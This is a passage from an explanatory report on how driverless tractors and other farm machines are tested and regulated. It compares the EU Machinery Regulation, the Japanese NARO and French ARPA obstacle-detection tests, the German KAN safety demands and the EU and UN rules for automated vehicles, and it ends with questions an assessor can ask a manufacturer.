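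A manufacturer that follows Part 4 also still needs its own evidence on detection to show that its machine meets the law. When a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has recognised, the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the European edition of Part 4 refers to the old Directive and marks the Directive's section on travelling as "not covered". The corresponding section of the new Regulation contains the duty to enclose the working area or detect obstacles.

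### The Japanese and French tests

Japan and France have written more specific tests, and each country's tests fix different conditions. Since 2018, Japan's agricultural research organisation NARO has inspected driverless machines, so far tractors and rice transplanters. *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test* (Konya and Kikuchi, 2024) describes the procedure. In France, the research institute INRAE worked with robot manufacturers on the four protocols of the Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA).

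| Condition | NARO tractor test | ARPA protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The ISO obstacle, for people and objects alike | The ISO obstacle, and a heated child dummy for people |
| Posture | Seated | Seated; the child stands or lies, along or across the path |
| Position | In front of the tractor and behind it | In the path, then to the side |
| Weather | No particular weather | Fog and rain in a chamber |
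| Working area | A rectangle of at least 50 × 20 m | An irregular, whale-shaped field, in proportion to the machine |
| Boundary | The machine must stay inside | One test orders the machine along a path that crosses the edge |

To pass the Japanese test, the tractor must give a warning when the obstacle is in an outer zone and stop without touching it when it is in an inner zone. It must also stop if it loses the connection to the operator's remote control. The test applies only to machines that somebody supervises from the field or nearby, so a pass is weak evidence that a tractor is safe working alone at night.

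Another, optional test checks that the tractor does not start moving when an obstacle is already close to it. Making it optional is surprising, because the first hazard Konya and Kikuchi list is a collision with somebody nearby as driverless work begins. In their field trials, people also walked on farm roads beside the fields, and the supervisor cannot send them away.

In the French weather test, the crew runs the fog or rain first without the obstacle and then with it. The first run is useful because it shows whether the weather alone triggers a detection, as seems to have happened with the laser scanner in Osnabrück. However, the machine stands still in the chamber, and the crew uses the ISO obstacle rather than the child dummy. A machine could therefore pass all four protocols without being tested on the child dummy in fog. The protocols do not cover every pair of their own conditions,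 which is the measure used for choosing test cases.

As Piovaccari and colleagues describe them, neither set includes a test in dust, on a slope or against a low sun. They also note that no internationally recognised certification exists yet. The OECD, which already maintains test codes for tractors, has a working group studying whether a common code of voluntary tests for robot tractors is feasible.

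### What German safety experts demand

KAN's *Driverless* (2025) sets out the position that Germany's occupational safety bodies agreed in July 2025. They are not opposed to driverless machines. With manually operated farm machines, at least half of all accidents happen as people climb on or off, and a machine without a driver avoids most of those. But they consider the international standards unsatisfactory so far, and make four demands:

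- The manufacturer must define the danger zones comprehensively, on the assumption that the public can generally enter them and that other machines may drive in.
- The machine must detect people reliably enough, including children and people with impaired abilities. The driver assistance systems now on sale do not achieve this.
- The same applies to a tractor with its implement. The tractor must recognise the implement and refuse to move if the combination is unsafe.
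- The test dummies must represent adults and children who are standing, kneeling or lying, in everyday clothes.

KAN left the technical details to manufacturers and standards committees so that they can follow the state of the art. As a result, "reliably enough" has no numerical threshold. A laboratory can obtain a dummy of a kneeling child, but it still has to decide whether 14 successful trials are enough or whether it needs 2,995.

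No manufacturers' association appears to have published a reply. The closest is the presentation by Hipp and Hummel, which predates the position by ten months. It describes the planned sensor tests as tests of protecting people, not specifically of detecting them. A machine that stops for every object does not need to know which ones are human, and stopping for every object is easier to prove. But a person lying down may be no higher than a heap of straw, so the machine must either stop for both or risk driving over both. Testing the manufacturers' approach therefore requires KAN's lying dummies as much as testing any other.

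### What road vehicle approval asks

Road vehicles need type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells it. The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to their preamble, the EU sets parameters for the traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios. The authority also assesses the validation results, particularly those from simulation, and receives data from vehicles in use. An unofficial guide, *EU ADS Type Approval*, lists the ODD first among the contents of the type-approval file.

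The EU has limited the effect of any misjudgement by capping registrations of each vehicle type, at 1,500 per year according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, and the EU is to lift the cap first for automated valet parking, a narrow use in which cars park themselves.

An older United Nations rule on automated lane keeping itself set the outer limits of the ODD. The French transport directorate DGITM (2022) quotes the rule's definition of an ODD as the conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". The two newer UN rules cover automated driving in general and rely more on the manufacturer's own evidence. One of them, summarised in *ADS* (2026) by the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, requires a safety management system, a safety case for the entire dynamic driving task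 (DDT), monitoring after the sale, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the responsible UN forum had approved rules for driverless vehicles. The text for type approval, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will be stopped if more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, but not to farm tractors.

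A draft guide to the UN rules explains how to define an ODD and structure the safety case. But according to a working document on GlobalAutoRegs, the first versions leave some matters open, including a common taxonomy for describing ODDs. Even where the law requires an ODD, two manufacturers may therefore submit descriptions that are hard to compare.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can ask a tractor or harvester maker the following questions. The Machinery Regulation is law only for the machines it covers, and the Japanese and French tests and KAN's position are not law.

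| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| Could a farmer tell from the instructions whether a particular field is inside the ODD? | Machinery Regulation: description of travel areas, working areas and danger zones |
| What keeps the machine out of each excluded condition, and what happens if somebody forgets a check? | Machinery Regulation: foreseeable misuse, and technical measures before warnings |
| If the field has no enclosure, which tests show that the machine detects people, domestic animals and other obstacles? | Machinery Regulation: enclosed zone or detection |
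| Did the braking tests combine the steepest slope, the heaviest implement and the most slippery ground in the ODD? | Machinery Regulation: braking under all permitted conditions |
| What can the supervisor see at the lowest permitted visibility? | Machinery Regulation: supervisory function |
| Which combinations inside the ODD did nobody test, and why? | Machinery Regulation: file on limitations, testing and validation |
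| Did the tests include children, and people lying or kneeling, in bad weather as well as good? | KAN on dummies; ARPA on fog and rain |
| Does the machine refuse to start when somebody is close to it, or when the implement is the wrong one? | NARO's optional starting test; KAN on implements |
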